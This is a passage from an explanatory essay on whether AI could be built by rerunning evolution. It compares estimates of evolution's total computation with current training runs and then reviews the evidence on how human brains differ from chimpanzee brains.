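The correction strengthens their claim that a century of growth in computing speed would not be enough, which was borderline on the printed figures. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote, Japan's K computer, ran at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster. A century at that rate multiplies speed by about 10<sup>15</sup>, which would bring a machine like the K computer almost exactly to the printed lower limit of 10<sup>31</sup>. With the corrected lower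 limit of 10<sup>34</sup>, the wait is about 120 years, and for the most detailed neuron models it is nearly 190.

The total is a better figure to compare than the speed, because it doesn't depend on assuming a one-year run. A year is also on the long side, since Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used for AI, finds economic reasons not to train a model for more than about nine months.

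### Cotra's evolution anchor

The best-known later estimate is part of a forecast that Ajeya Cotra wrote for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI with the methods of 2020. By transformative she meant software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her six answers is the evolution anchor, which has three inputs:

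- The first animals with neurons lived about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds.
- At any moment since then, about 10<sup>21</sup> animals were alive.
- The average animal was something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP/s.

Multiplying these gives 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. Cotra chose nematodes because there are so many of them. Today's seven billion or so people may perform nearly as much computation as all nematodes, but for most of the past there were few people or none.

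Cotra's total is close to the lowest in the table above, but this agreement provides limited reassurance. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra in effect assumed far fewer neurons than Shulman and Bostrom did, and about 33 FLOP/s for each, which is near the low end of their range. If a simulation has to reproduce a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, the total would be tens of thousands of times higher than Cotra's.

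Her other anchors are all lower. Three of them assume a neural network that uses about ten times as much computation per second as a human brain. They differ in how much experience the network needs before anyone can tell whether a change improved it.

| Anchor | What it takes as its guide | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
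| Short horizon | Network that gets feedback after about half a minute | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | Network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Network that gets feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Long horizon | Network that gets feedback after about a year | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' brains since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

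Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that none of these amounts of computation would be enough. She was therefore about 90% confident that the evolution anchor's amount or less would work, though she doubted that evolution was the best guide. She saw straightforward ways to improve on natural selection, which would lower the figure. But she had left out whatever came before true neurons, as well as the computation needed to simulate the DNA of the earliest animals, which might exceed that needed for their few neurons. She let these errors offset each other and called this "an easy fudge".

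### The world around the brains

Both estimates cover only brains. A simulated animal also needs a body with senses and muscles, and an environment in which intelligence is an advantage. Engineers would have to compute a substitute for the physical world, which evolution already had.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt, 2023) collects several estimates of the computation needed to simulate an environment. Nuño Sempere suggested using existing simulations as yardsticks. The hardware recommended for the video game Minecraft runs at about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s, and a supercomputer simulation of the Earth's atmosphere needed a machine with a peak of about 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running such a simulation throughout the history of nervous systems would add between 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> and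 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, which is negligible next to 10<sup>41</sup>.

However, that covers only one game or one atmosphere, and Cotra's rerun has 10<sup>21</sup> animals at a time. If each animal's surroundings needed as much computation as a game of Minecraft, the total would be 5 × 10<sup>48</sup> FLOP. A worm in the soil probably needs much less, but anything over 10,000 FLOP/s for its surroundings would exceed the computation for its brain.

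A blogger called Meandering Moose went further and proposed simulating atoms at one operation per atom per second, which comes to 10<sup>60</sup> FLOP. That rate is far too low to capture chemistry, because chemists' simulations usually advance by about 10<sup>-15</sup> seconds per step and so need about 10<sup>15</sup> steps to cover one second.

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that anyone would need such detail. They think an environment designed to evolve intelligence would work better than a copy of nature, because it could reward abstract reasoning instead of fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. That is plausible, but nobody knows how simple a world can be before selection in it stops producing general intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours trying to work out how little detail would be enough, and made little progress.

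Engineers could avoid simulating a world by giving the creatures robot bodies and putting them in the real one. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the search would then run in real time, so repeating the important developments might take millions of years. The robots would also have to survive and reproduce in the wild.

Jennifer Lin, another critic, raised a more basic problem. A rerun of evolution needs a set of possible brain designs at least as rich as the one evolution searched, and nobody knows how to specify one. For instance, brains have much more complicated wiring than the artificial neural networks of 2020, and can rewire themselves during an animal's life. Baum similarly argued that the way genomes are organised makes them good material for evolution to work on. If so, some of the relevant progress happened before neurons existed, and counting neurons leaves it out.

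### An estimate from sunlight

According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Ege Erdil reached his figure of 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP by treating the whole Earth as a computer with a limited supply of energy, a method that doesn't require counting animals.

1. The Earth has an energy budget of about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> joules a year, which it receives as sunlight and radiates back into space.
2. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, called the Landauer limit. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, about the temperature of space, the Earth's budget would pay for some 10<sup>47</sup> erasures a year.
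3. Erdil reduced this by two or three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) because one arithmetic operation probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, and by four or five because real systems are much less efficient than the limit. He took off another two or three because most sunlight does nothing for evolution, and two because the Earth's surface is at about 300 degrees above absolute zero, not 3.
4. He was left with about 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP a year, or 10<sup>45</sup> over a billion years.

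The reductions add up to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude, so the method gives a range of 10<sup>43</sup> to 10<sup>46</sup> FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the rate at which a human brain, or a whole human body, turns energy into computation. Their totals are 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP, just below Cotra's. They too had to guess how many operations a nervous system performs, so their totals are not fully independent support for her figure.

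The method also limits only how much computing evolution itself could have done. Ahuja and Schmidt note that a computer may use much more energy to simulate a process than the process itself uses. An engineer who simulated evolution could therefore need more energy than sunlight supplied to the Earth.

### Evolution's waste

All these totals assume that engineers would copy the search as it happened. They surely would not, because natural selection was a very wasteful way to look for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons, and Cotra adds the last two.

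- Evolution did not aim at intelligence. A cleverer animal leaves more offspring only if its cleverness is worth the extra food and the slower growth that it often requires. Where most animals die young, learning has little time to pay off.
- Much of selection's effect went into other traits. Immune systems and parasites, for example, keep evolving in response to each other.
- The same lethal mutations keep appearing. Evolution also can't use the effect of one mutation to predict the effect of a similar one.
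- Lineages get stuck on designs that any small change would make worse. An engineer could notice this and relax the selection for a while, or set a series of gradually harder tests.
- Survival is a noisy test, since an animal with a slightly better brain may get eaten anyway.
- The number of animals depended on how many a habitat could feed, which is probably far more than an efficient search would need.

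A large part of the selection in the history of life may have acted on the chemistry of metabolism, which engineers don't need to reproduce. But a count of evolution's searching that begins with the first neurons already leaves out most of that selection, so subtracting it again would count the same saving twice.

Evolution was wasteful, but its advantages explain how it could succeed despite the waste. It ran something like 10<sup>21</sup> tests at once for hundreds of millions of years, and every animal gathered the energy for its own test, whereas engineers have to pay for each test they run.

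### Five orders of magnitude or twenty-five

Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding evolution's waste would reduce the computation needed to repeat its search by many orders of magnitude, but they found no basis for saying how many. For all they knew, it could be 5, 10 or 25.

That range is so wide that the search could be easy for engineers or far beyond them. If the savings are 25 orders of magnitude and the simplest neuron models are good enough, the search takes 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. A single H100, a widely used AI chip that performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would finish in half a minute. If the savings are only 5 orders of magnitude and the most detailed models are necessary, the search takes 4 × 10<sup>46</sup> FLOP, which no foreseeable computer could perform.

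One can try to narrow the range by estimating each saving separately. Testing a simulated animal for an hour instead of two weeks would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 336 if the hour were just as informative. Keeping 10<sup>10</sup> animals instead of 10<sup>21</sup> would reduce it by eleven orders of magnitude if the smaller population found the same improvements just as quickly. But a small population produces fewer useful mutations in each generation, so it might need many more generations. The savings also overlap, because a less noisy test would help make a smaller population sufficient.

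To find out how they combine, someone would have to run such a search until it produced intelligence, or know how good and bad designs for minds are arranged among the possible designs. The two sides disagree about whether a smooth path of improvements leads to intelligence. Experiments on easier problems help only a little, since a trick that greatly shortens the search on one problem may barely shorten it on another.

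There is some evidence that engineers can succeed with far less computation than evolution used. Cotra points out that machine learning has made substantial progress this way on recognising objects and controlling movement, which animals were under strong selection to do well. She also mentions that training AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which on her figures is what the world's animals performed every hundredth of a second. If engineers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons.

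One reason for the difference is that engineers usually train networks by gradient descent. After each batch of examples, the computer works out whether slightly increasing each adjustable number in the network would increase or reduce the errors, then changes all the numbers at once. This takes only about three times as much computation as running the network on the examples. By comparison, an animal's life provides natural selection with little more than a count of surviving offspring, which doesn't show how particular genes contributed. Gradient descent is much like the directed changes that Turing hoped would make his method faster than evolution.

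Gradient descent makes rerunning evolution a poor plan, but it doesn't show how much work building an intelligent mind will take. It can improve a network only according to the measure of error its designers choose, and nobody has a measure of general intelligence as simple as winning a game.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thinks it is a mistake to forecast AI from estimates of evolution's computation. Yudkowsky (2021) makes this case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* through an imaginary conversation that runs from 1988 to 2020. In the part set in 2006, someone calculates that brains before modern humans performed a total of 10<sup>43</sup> operations, and concludes that general AI must be a long way off. Yudkowsky replies that the figure is irrelevant.

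Yudkowsky's main argument is an analogy between computation and energy. A human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that general AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers obviously use energy in very different ways. He argues that they also use computation in very different ways, and that people find comparisons of computation more convincing only because they know less about how each uses it.

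Yudkowsky also cites Moravec's 1988 prediction that strong AI would arrive around 2010, when supercomputers would reach the 10 trillion operations a second that Moravec attributed to the brain. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, by Yudkowsky's account, but strong AI did not follow. Yudkowsky says the arrival date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about making minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first appears on a graph, and people know almost nothing about the third.

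This is a strong objection to using 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, or any other biological total, as a best guess. It is a weaker objection to using the total as an upper limit, which is closer to how Cotra used it when she said this amount or less would probably be enough. If evolution's search needed no great luck, a sufficiently faithful rerun should succeed, however differently brains and computers work. Giving a computer 20 watts provides no such guarantee, because it also needs a suitable program.

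A faithful rerun of evolution would take more than 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, because it would also have to include the bodies and their surroundings. If evolution had to pass several hard steps, the rerun would also need enough extra searching to make up for our luck in getting past them. The resulting limit may be sound but is too high to be useful. The 10<sup>41</sup> figure leaves these things out, so it is a limit only if engineers can replace them with little extra computation.

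Cotra's own confidence came mostly from the size of the training run, which would be almost twenty orders of magnitude larger than anything people could reasonably afford in 2020. She saw little reason for even an expert to be sure that a run of that size would fail. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about the methods. He suspected that the design behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, however large anyone made it.

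Ahuja and Schmidt report another reply, from comments by Carl Shulman and someone named Vanessa. In this view, researchers find the best methods for a given amount of computing power fairly soon after they get it, so new ideas mostly follow from better hardware. If that is right, forecasts based on computing power are more useful than Yudkowsky allows, but it still doesn't make evolution's total the right amount to base them on.

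### How the forecast held up

The blogger Scott Alexander looked back at the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). He found that progress had come mainly from more computing power and had been about as smooth and measurable as Cotra expected. The fundamentally new approach that Yudkowsky thought likely had not appeared. But Cotra's headline forecast, which put general AI around the 2050s, no longer seemed plausible to Alexander, and Yudkowsky had been right to expect it sooner.

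Cotra's biggest error was underestimating how quickly training methods would improve. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, whose performance researchers could match by 2019 with 1/44 of the computation. Later work showed that improvement is much faster on harder tasks, where researchers haven't already found the easy gains. Alexander reports that methods became about three times as efficient each year, whereas forecasts like Cotra's had assumed a yearly gain of about 30%.

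When he combined this with the growth in computing power, he found that the effective amount had risen 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold, a difference of more than 200 times over five years. The mistake also shows why nobody can measure evolution's inefficiency on a small problem and apply the result to a large one. A few years of research on neural networks made this forecast badly wrong, and savings on a search that nobody has run are far harder to predict.

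The evolution anchor had little to do with the error. Alexander says that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so that using only a brain-sized network with feedback after hours or days gives nearly the same date. (He gives the evolution anchor as 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP, but Cotra's figure is 10<sup>41</sup>.)

### The largest training runs

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It estimates 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> for Grok-3, which in February 2025 became the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10<sup>26</sup>.

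Larger runs have probably happened since, but companies often don't publish the figures. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, quotes a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that its training took around 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Where a company discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. Errors of that size hardly matter when comparing training runs with evolution's total.

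Cotra's 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP is 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4. On her estimate, the world's animals together performed as much computation as Grok 4's training every 50 seconds for about 600 million years. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, Amazon and Anthropic's in New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips. Running at full speed, it would need more than four trillion years to reach 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP.

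The compute used in training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a run would reach 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP in about twenty years. But Epoch AI finds that most of the growth since 2010 came from higher spending, which can't keep multiplying for two more decades when a single data centre already costs $35 billion. If spending stopped growing and hardware improved only at the rate Shulman and Bostrom assumed, reaching 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP would take nearly a century.

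Premise 3″ is false for a straightforward rerun of evolution, and will probably stay false for a long time even on the lowest estimate of the computation required.

The companies that train these models use gradient descent and text written largely by people instead of rerunning evolution, so the gap does not show that human-level AI is 14 orders of magnitude away. On Cotra's figures, a human brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP between birth and age 32, so Grok 4's training already took some 500 times as much computation as a person needs to grow up and master a profession. A person needs so little partly because evolution had already shaped the newborn brain. Training on human writing likewise gives a model some of what evolved minds have worked out, without repeating the search that produced those minds.

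## How human brains differ from chimpanzee brains

Nearly all of the evolution that shaped the newborn human brain happened before humans existed. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split between our ancestors and those of chimpanzees to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. The period since then is about 1% of the 600 million years since the first animals with neurons. Many people who use the evolutionary argument add that human brains differ little from chimpanzee brains, so evolution can't have needed much new design to get from one to the other.

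The claim that evolution changed the brain "little" could mean that it made only a few changes, that it made many small ones, or that it only enlarged the brain. One change can have a larger effect than a million others, so evidence for one of these meanings may not support another.

### What the percentages count

Geneticists compare the genomes of two species by lining up the stretches that correspond and counting the letters that differ. The original chimpanzee genome paper of 2005 did this for 2.4 billion letters and found that 1.23% of them differed between humans and chimpanzees. *MUMmer4*, a paper about alignment software, describes a later comparison that covered 16% more DNA and found a difference of 1.93%. The later figure is higher partly because of the extra DNA and partly because the methods differed.

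These figures leave out DNA that has no clear counterpart in the other species. Yoo and colleagues sequenced the genomes of six ape species almost completely, including repetitive regions that earlier projects had skipped. Depending on which apes they compared, between 12.5% and 27.3% of a genome either failed to align or didn't match the other one-to-one. For humans and chimpanzees, the total difference is between 13.3% and 14.9%, according to *Human and Chimpanzee* (2025), an article on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb.

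The article uses a stretch of 60 DNA letters to explain the gap between the 1% and 15% figures. One letter differs between the species, and the human version also has nine extra letters in a row. A single mutation usually inserts a whole block like this, so counting mutations gives two differences, or 3.3%, while counting letters gives ten, or 16.7%. Both the 1% and 15% figures are correct because they count different things, though creationist writers announced that the 15% figure had disproved the 1% figure.

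Neither percentage measures a difference in ability. If every letter in a gap counts, the DNA of two chimpanzees can differ by 8.8% and that of two gorillas by up to 13.8%, slightly more than the 13.3% that gaps contribute to the difference between a human and a chimpanzee. Nobody thinks that two gorillas differ mentally as much as a person and a chimpanzee do. Much of the DNA in the gaps is repetitive and has no known function, and some gaps appear only because software has trouble aligning repeats.

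The 1% figure is also a poor guide to ability. A 1.2% difference across the genome's three billion letters is 36 million differences. If about half arose on the human side, our ancestors accumulated about 18 million changes. Most of these probably had no effect, but thousands could still have mattered.

A few genetic changes can also have large effects. Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?* quotes several geneticists on this point. Katie Pollard says that most of the differences lie in the 98% or so of the genome that doesn't code for proteins. Some of that DNA regulates when and where in the body a gene is active, so changing one letter can affect a whole stage of growth. Similarly, adding one digit to a program can make it repeat a step a thousand times instead of a hundred.

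Humans and chimpanzees have largely the same genes. Yoo and colleagues found counterparts in the other apes for at least 99% of human genes, but estimate that slightly more than 1,000 genes have been gained, duplicated or lost compared with humans. The Panda's Thumb cites a 2005 study in which humans and chimpanzees differed particularly little in how active their genes are in the brain.

### A scaled-up primate brain

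A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 400 grams and a human's about 1.5 kilograms. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has argued that this larger size and the extra neurons that come with it account for most of what makes the human brain special.

Biologists used to treat brain size as a measure of the number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent developed a way to count neurons by breaking brain tissue down into an even suspension of cell nuclei, then counting the nuclei in small samples and using a marker to identify the ones from neurons. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel reports that the relation between brain size and neuron count differs between groups of mammals. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as heavy, because the neurons are also larger, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only 10 or 11 times as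 heavy. So a primate's brain can hold far more neurons than a rodent's brain of the same weight.

Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, estimated that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of that size. If neuron count is proportional to brain size among primates, a chimpanzee's brain should have about 23 billion.

The cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer part, is heavily involved in perception, planning and language. It makes up 82% of the human brain's mass but has only 19% of its neurons, a share similar to that in other mammals. *The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution* gives 16.3 billion cortical neurons for humans and about 8 billion for chimpanzees. Herculano-Houzel puts the chimpanzee figure at six to seven billion in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*.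 Humans have at least twice as many, which she calls "remarkable, but it is not exceptional".

The figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain because it comes from the brains of only four men, as Goriely (2024) points out in *Eighty-six billion and counting*. The true average for men could be from 73 to 99 billion. Lent's group later used the same method on five women's brains, and the corresponding range was 61 to 73 billion. Goriely doesn't think sex explains the difference, and nobody knows what does. Even the lowest of these figures is well over twice the estimate for a chimpanzee, so the claim that humans have many more neurons is safe, but humans may not fit the primate rule exactly.

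The number of cortical neurons also varies widely among people. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, lists three studies whose counts together range from 7.2 to 32 billion. In each study, some people had about twice as many as others. The lowest human counts overlap with estimates for chimpanzees, though the overlap may not be real because the studies used different methods. But if healthy people can talk, plan and do arithmetic with half as many cortical neurons as others, the number of neurons can't be the whole difference between humans and chimpanzees.

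"Scaled-up" also refers only to cells and mass. The counting method destroys the tissue and all evidence of how the neurons were connected.

### Evidence that evolution rearranged the brain

Researchers who think that evolution reorganised the human brain have often pointed to the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that is important for planning and decisions. Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018) found that its share of the cortex's grey matter, which contains the bodies of neurons, is as much as 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees. The ratio was 1.7 for the region's underlying white matter, which consists mostly of the long fibres that connect neurons.

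Herculano-Houzel's group had concluded the opposite in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016), finding that the prefrontal region has about 8% of the cortex's neurons in both humans and other primates. Both results for grey matter could be right, because a region can take up a larger share of the volume without having a larger share of the neurons. The disagreement over white matter is harder to resolve, because Herculano-Houzel's group found no more prefrontal white matter than the number of neurons would predict. Even on Donahue and colleagues' figures, the growth of the whole brain added much more to the prefrontal cortex than its larger share did.

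Other parts of the brain also grew unevenly. *The uniqueness of human vulnerability to brain aging in great ape evolution* (2024) compares average brain scans of the two species. Relative to the overall increase in brain size, the area just above the eyes expanded most. Several other areas that combine information from different senses also expanded a lot, while areas for vision and movement expanded less.

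Connections may be a better basis for comparison than size. *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas* (2025) compares connections because they help to predict what a brain area does, and its size doesn't. *Evolutionary Convergence of the Arcuate Fasciculus in Marmosets and Humans* (2025) maps connections in humans, chimpanzees and two kinds of monkey. Human connections stand out in parts of the temporal, frontal and parietal lobes and in the anterior cingulate cortex, near the middle of the brain.

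One difference in the human brain is in the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres important for language. Its connection to one part of the frontal lobe is weak in macaques, stronger in marmosets and strongest in humans. Marmosets are small monkeys without language, so some strengthening of this connection is evidently not enough to produce language.

Some rewiring happens just because a brain gets bigger. Across the 14 primate species in *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, whose brains span a 350-fold range of sizes, larger brains have sparser long-range connections, more tightly connected local clusters and greater differences between the left and right sides. *In the Light of Evolution* gives Herculano-Houzel's rule that the number of cortical neurons with long fibres in primates is proportional to *N*<sup>0.841</sup>, where *N* is the number of neurons in the cortex. The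 human cortex has about twice as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, so by this rule it would have only about 1.8 times as many with long fibres.

A difference in wiring is therefore not enough to show that evolution redesigned anything. Showing that would require comparing the human brain with what an ordinary primate brain would look like at the same size. Size may well explain why human connections are sparser overall, but it is less clear why size would strengthen a particular connection to the arcuate fasciculus.

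### Neurons, cell types and slower growth

In *Beyond scaling*, Werbos and Wack (2026) argue for a more radical difference, in the neurons themselves. They rely on a study of one type of cortical neuron in ten mammals, from a tiny shrew to humans. The study examined ion channels, the pores in a neuron's membrane that produce its electrical signals by letting charged particles through. Larger neurons have less surface for their volume, but in nine of the species they made up for this with more channels in each patch of membrane, so the channels' total capacity per unit of brain volume stayed the same. Human neurons have far fewer of some channels than this rule predicts.

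Werbos and Wack suggest that the human brain saves energy this way and uses it for long-range communication. They describe this as a change in architecture rather than just more of the same.

The ion-channel result is the best candidate for something new in human neurons, but the ten species studied included no chimpanzees or other non-human apes. The change could have happened before the human and chimpanzee lineages split, in which case it would not be a difference between them. The idea about energy is also speculative. Werbos and Wack note that humans have a great deal of white matter, but they also report that white matter grows faster than grey matter across 59 mammals. A mammal with ten times the grey matter has about 17 times the white matter, so a brain as large as ours would have plenty of white matter without any special energy saving.

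There is little evidence that human brains contain entirely new kinds of cells. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* (2026) reports that almost all the brain structures and cell types found in mice also exist in primates. This comparison is coarse, since cells of the same type can differ in number, shape and gene activity. Still, if mice and primates share nearly all their cell types, humans and chimpanzees are unlikely to have evolved many new ones in the much shorter time since they split.

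Much of the difference may come from the timing of brain growth. According to *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, the human brain is large mainly because the fast growth of the foetal brain continues into early infancy, and changes in a few regulators were enough to prolong it. Longer growth could alter both a brain's size and its wiring without a separate mutation for each region.

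### Genes that delay the making of neurons

Neurons grow from progenitor cells. When a progenitor divides, it can make more progenitors or make neurons, which don't divide again. If every progenitor made copies of itself for one extra round before turning to neurons, the final number of neurons would double. Humans have roughly twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, 16 billion compared with 8 billion. Real progenitors don't divide in step like this, but the arithmetic shows how a small change in timing could greatly enlarge a brain.

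Several genes found only in humans have effects of this kind. One of them, *ARHGAP11B*, began as a partial copy of an older gene, *ARHGAP11A*, after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The copy gained its effect on progenitors only when a single DNA letter changed from C to G, as *The Gliocentric Brain* explains. Neanderthals and Denisovans, two extinct groups of humans, also had the gene.

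*Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* describes tests in organoids, small clumps of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. Adding the gene *ARHGAP11B* to chimpanzee organoids doubled the number of basal progenitors, the progenitor cells that matter most for enlarging the cortex. Blocking the gene's protein in human organoids reduced the number to the chimpanzee level. Removing both *ARHGAP11A* and *ARHGAP11B* from human tissue reduced one important kind of basal progenitor, and restoring the genes one at a time showed that the loss of *ARHGAP11B* was responsible.

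Organoids never grow into brains, so other researchers put the gene into animals. Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018) found that ferrets with the gene had more of these progenitors, produced neurons for longer and had more neurons in the upper layers of the cortex (*Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*). In another experiment, marmoset foetuses with the gene had folds in the cortex by day 101 of a 150-day pregnancy, when a normal marmoset's cortex is smooth.

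These experiments measured cells and folds, not intelligence. But Lei Xing and colleagues reported in 2021 that mice with the gene had a larger cortex and more flexible memory. This is some evidence that the extra neurons are useful, though more flexible memory in mice is still far from human reasoning.

*NOTCH2NL* is a family of three nearly identical genes that arose when a stretch of about 70,000 DNA letters containing part of the gene *NOTCH2* was duplicated. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (2026) notes that several other primates have similar sequences, but only humans appear to make the protein in the developing brain. The protein strengthens a signal that keeps progenitor cells copying themselves.

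*Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* describes an experiment in which researchers added a version of *NOTCH2NL* to progenitors grown from human stem cells. The cells kept dividing for longer and eventually produced more neurons. Deleting the *NOTCH2NL* genes from human organoids made the organoids smaller, and their progenitors turned into neurons too early, according to *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis*. *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* links missing copies of *NOTCH2NL* in patients to abnormally small heads and extra copies to abnormally large ones.

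A change outside the genes can have a similar effect. HARE5, a regulatory region whose sequence differs slightly between humans and chimpanzees, controls a gene involved in brain growth. In 2015 Lomax Boyd, Debra Silver and colleagues made mice in which either the human or the chimpanzee version controlled an added copy of that gene. The progenitors divided faster with the human version, and the brains of those mouse embryos were about 12% larger. Human DNA has changed unusually fast in many other regions, and *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes* (2026) uses the new ape genomes to refine the list. For most of them, nobody has yet done a similar experiment.

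*The Principle of Cortical Development and Evolution* gives a reason to doubt that a few mutations made the human brain. A chimpanzee's cortex has nearly five times as many neurons as a macaque's, and human-specific genes played no part in that increase. The cortex can evidently expand through other mechanisms, which may have continued to operate in our ancestors. Blocking the human-specific gene *ARHGAP11B* shows that human tissue now needs it, but not how much of the original growth it caused.

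### How much design selection could have added

Since nobody can list the changes that mattered, some writers have tried to put an upper limit on how many there were by asking how fast natural selection can work. Suppose every couple has four children, and the two with the better genes survive to reproduce. Selection then keeps half of each generation, which amounts to a single yes-or-no choice, or one bit of information.

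Six million years is about 300,000 generations of 20 years each. At one bit per generation:

300,000 generations × 1 bit = 300,000 bits ≈ 40 kilobytes

That is about as much information as 6,000 words of plain English. It would have to cover every change selection made to our ancestors in that time, including upright walking and bare skin, so only part of it would describe the brain.

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane made an even more restrictive estimate in 1957, that selection could replace about one gene every 300 generations. That rate allows for only 1,000 replacements since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Later geneticists objected that Haldane had treated each gene as a separate burden on the population, when a single death can remove several bad genes at once.

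The physicist David MacKay showed how much difference sex can make to evolution in his 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. In his model, every gene has a good and a bad version, and an animal's fitness is the number of good versions it has. Without sex, a child can be fitter than its parent only through a beneficial mutation, and selection adds about one bit of information per generation. With sex, children inherit different mixtures of their parents' genes, so some get many more good versions than others.

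Suppose there are 10,000 genes and each animal has a 50% chance of having the good version of each one. The average animal has 5,000 good genes, with a standard deviation of √10,000 / 2, or 50. If only the better half of the animals breed, the average rises by about 40 good genes in one generation. Mating then reshuffles the genes, and selection can act again. The gain grows with the square root of the number of genes, so with 100 million genes it would start at about 4,000 per generation. Animals would have the good version of nearly all of them after a few tens of thousands of generations, a small fraction of the time since humans and chimpanzees split.

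In this model, the speed of selection hardly limits human evolution. But the model's assumptions strongly favor fast evolution. It starts with a population in which any two animals differ at half of their genes, whereas Live Science reports that any two people share about 99.9% of their DNA. It also assumes that the benefit or harm of each gene doesn't depend on the other genes, which is unlikely for something as interconnected as a brain. Our ancestors may, however, have had more genetic variation than we do. Yoo and colleagues estimate that the population from which humans and chimpanzees descend had an effective size of about 198,000, which is large for an ape.

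The amount of new design could therefore plausibly be anywhere from a few kilobytes to many megabytes. A few kilobytes might hold a small program, while many megabytes would have room for thousands of separate adjustments to the brain. Even an exact figure would not measure how much those changes accomplished, because the single-letter change that gave *ARHGAP11B* its effect takes only two bits to describe, plus the bits needed to specify its place in the genome.

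### Few changes, small changes or only size

The evidence suggests that most of the changes were small. Humans and chimpanzees have nearly the same genes and probably nearly the same types of brain cell. Most of the differences researchers have found are differences of degree, such as more rounds of division before progenitor cells become neurons, a longer period of fast growth, or a stronger connection between two regions that other primates also have. The unusual ion channels of human neurons may be an exception, if chimpanzees turn out to lack them.

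There is much less evidence that the changes were few. Geneticists have found a handful of mutations with large effects on brain growth, partly because large effects are the easiest to find. Thousands of mutations with tiny effects could be just as important, and an experiment that alters one gene at a time would probably miss them.

A difference in size alone doesn't fit the evidence well either. Size accounts for most of the increase in neurons and some of the rewiring, but brain regions grew by different amounts, and some of their connections changed in ways that size doesn't obviously explain. Nobody has grown a chimpanzee brain to human size without changing the rest of its design, so nobody knows how intelligent such an animal would be.

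## What the small difference from chimpanzees implies for engineers

In about six million years our own line went from apes to builders of nuclear reactors, with brains that an anatomist would still recognise as ape brains. Many people conclude that the step from animal-level to human-level intelligence is short, and that engineers who can match a chimpanzee will soon match a person. Their inference has four parts:

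1. The biological change from our common ancestor with chimpanzees to humans was small.
2. The gain in ability was enormous.
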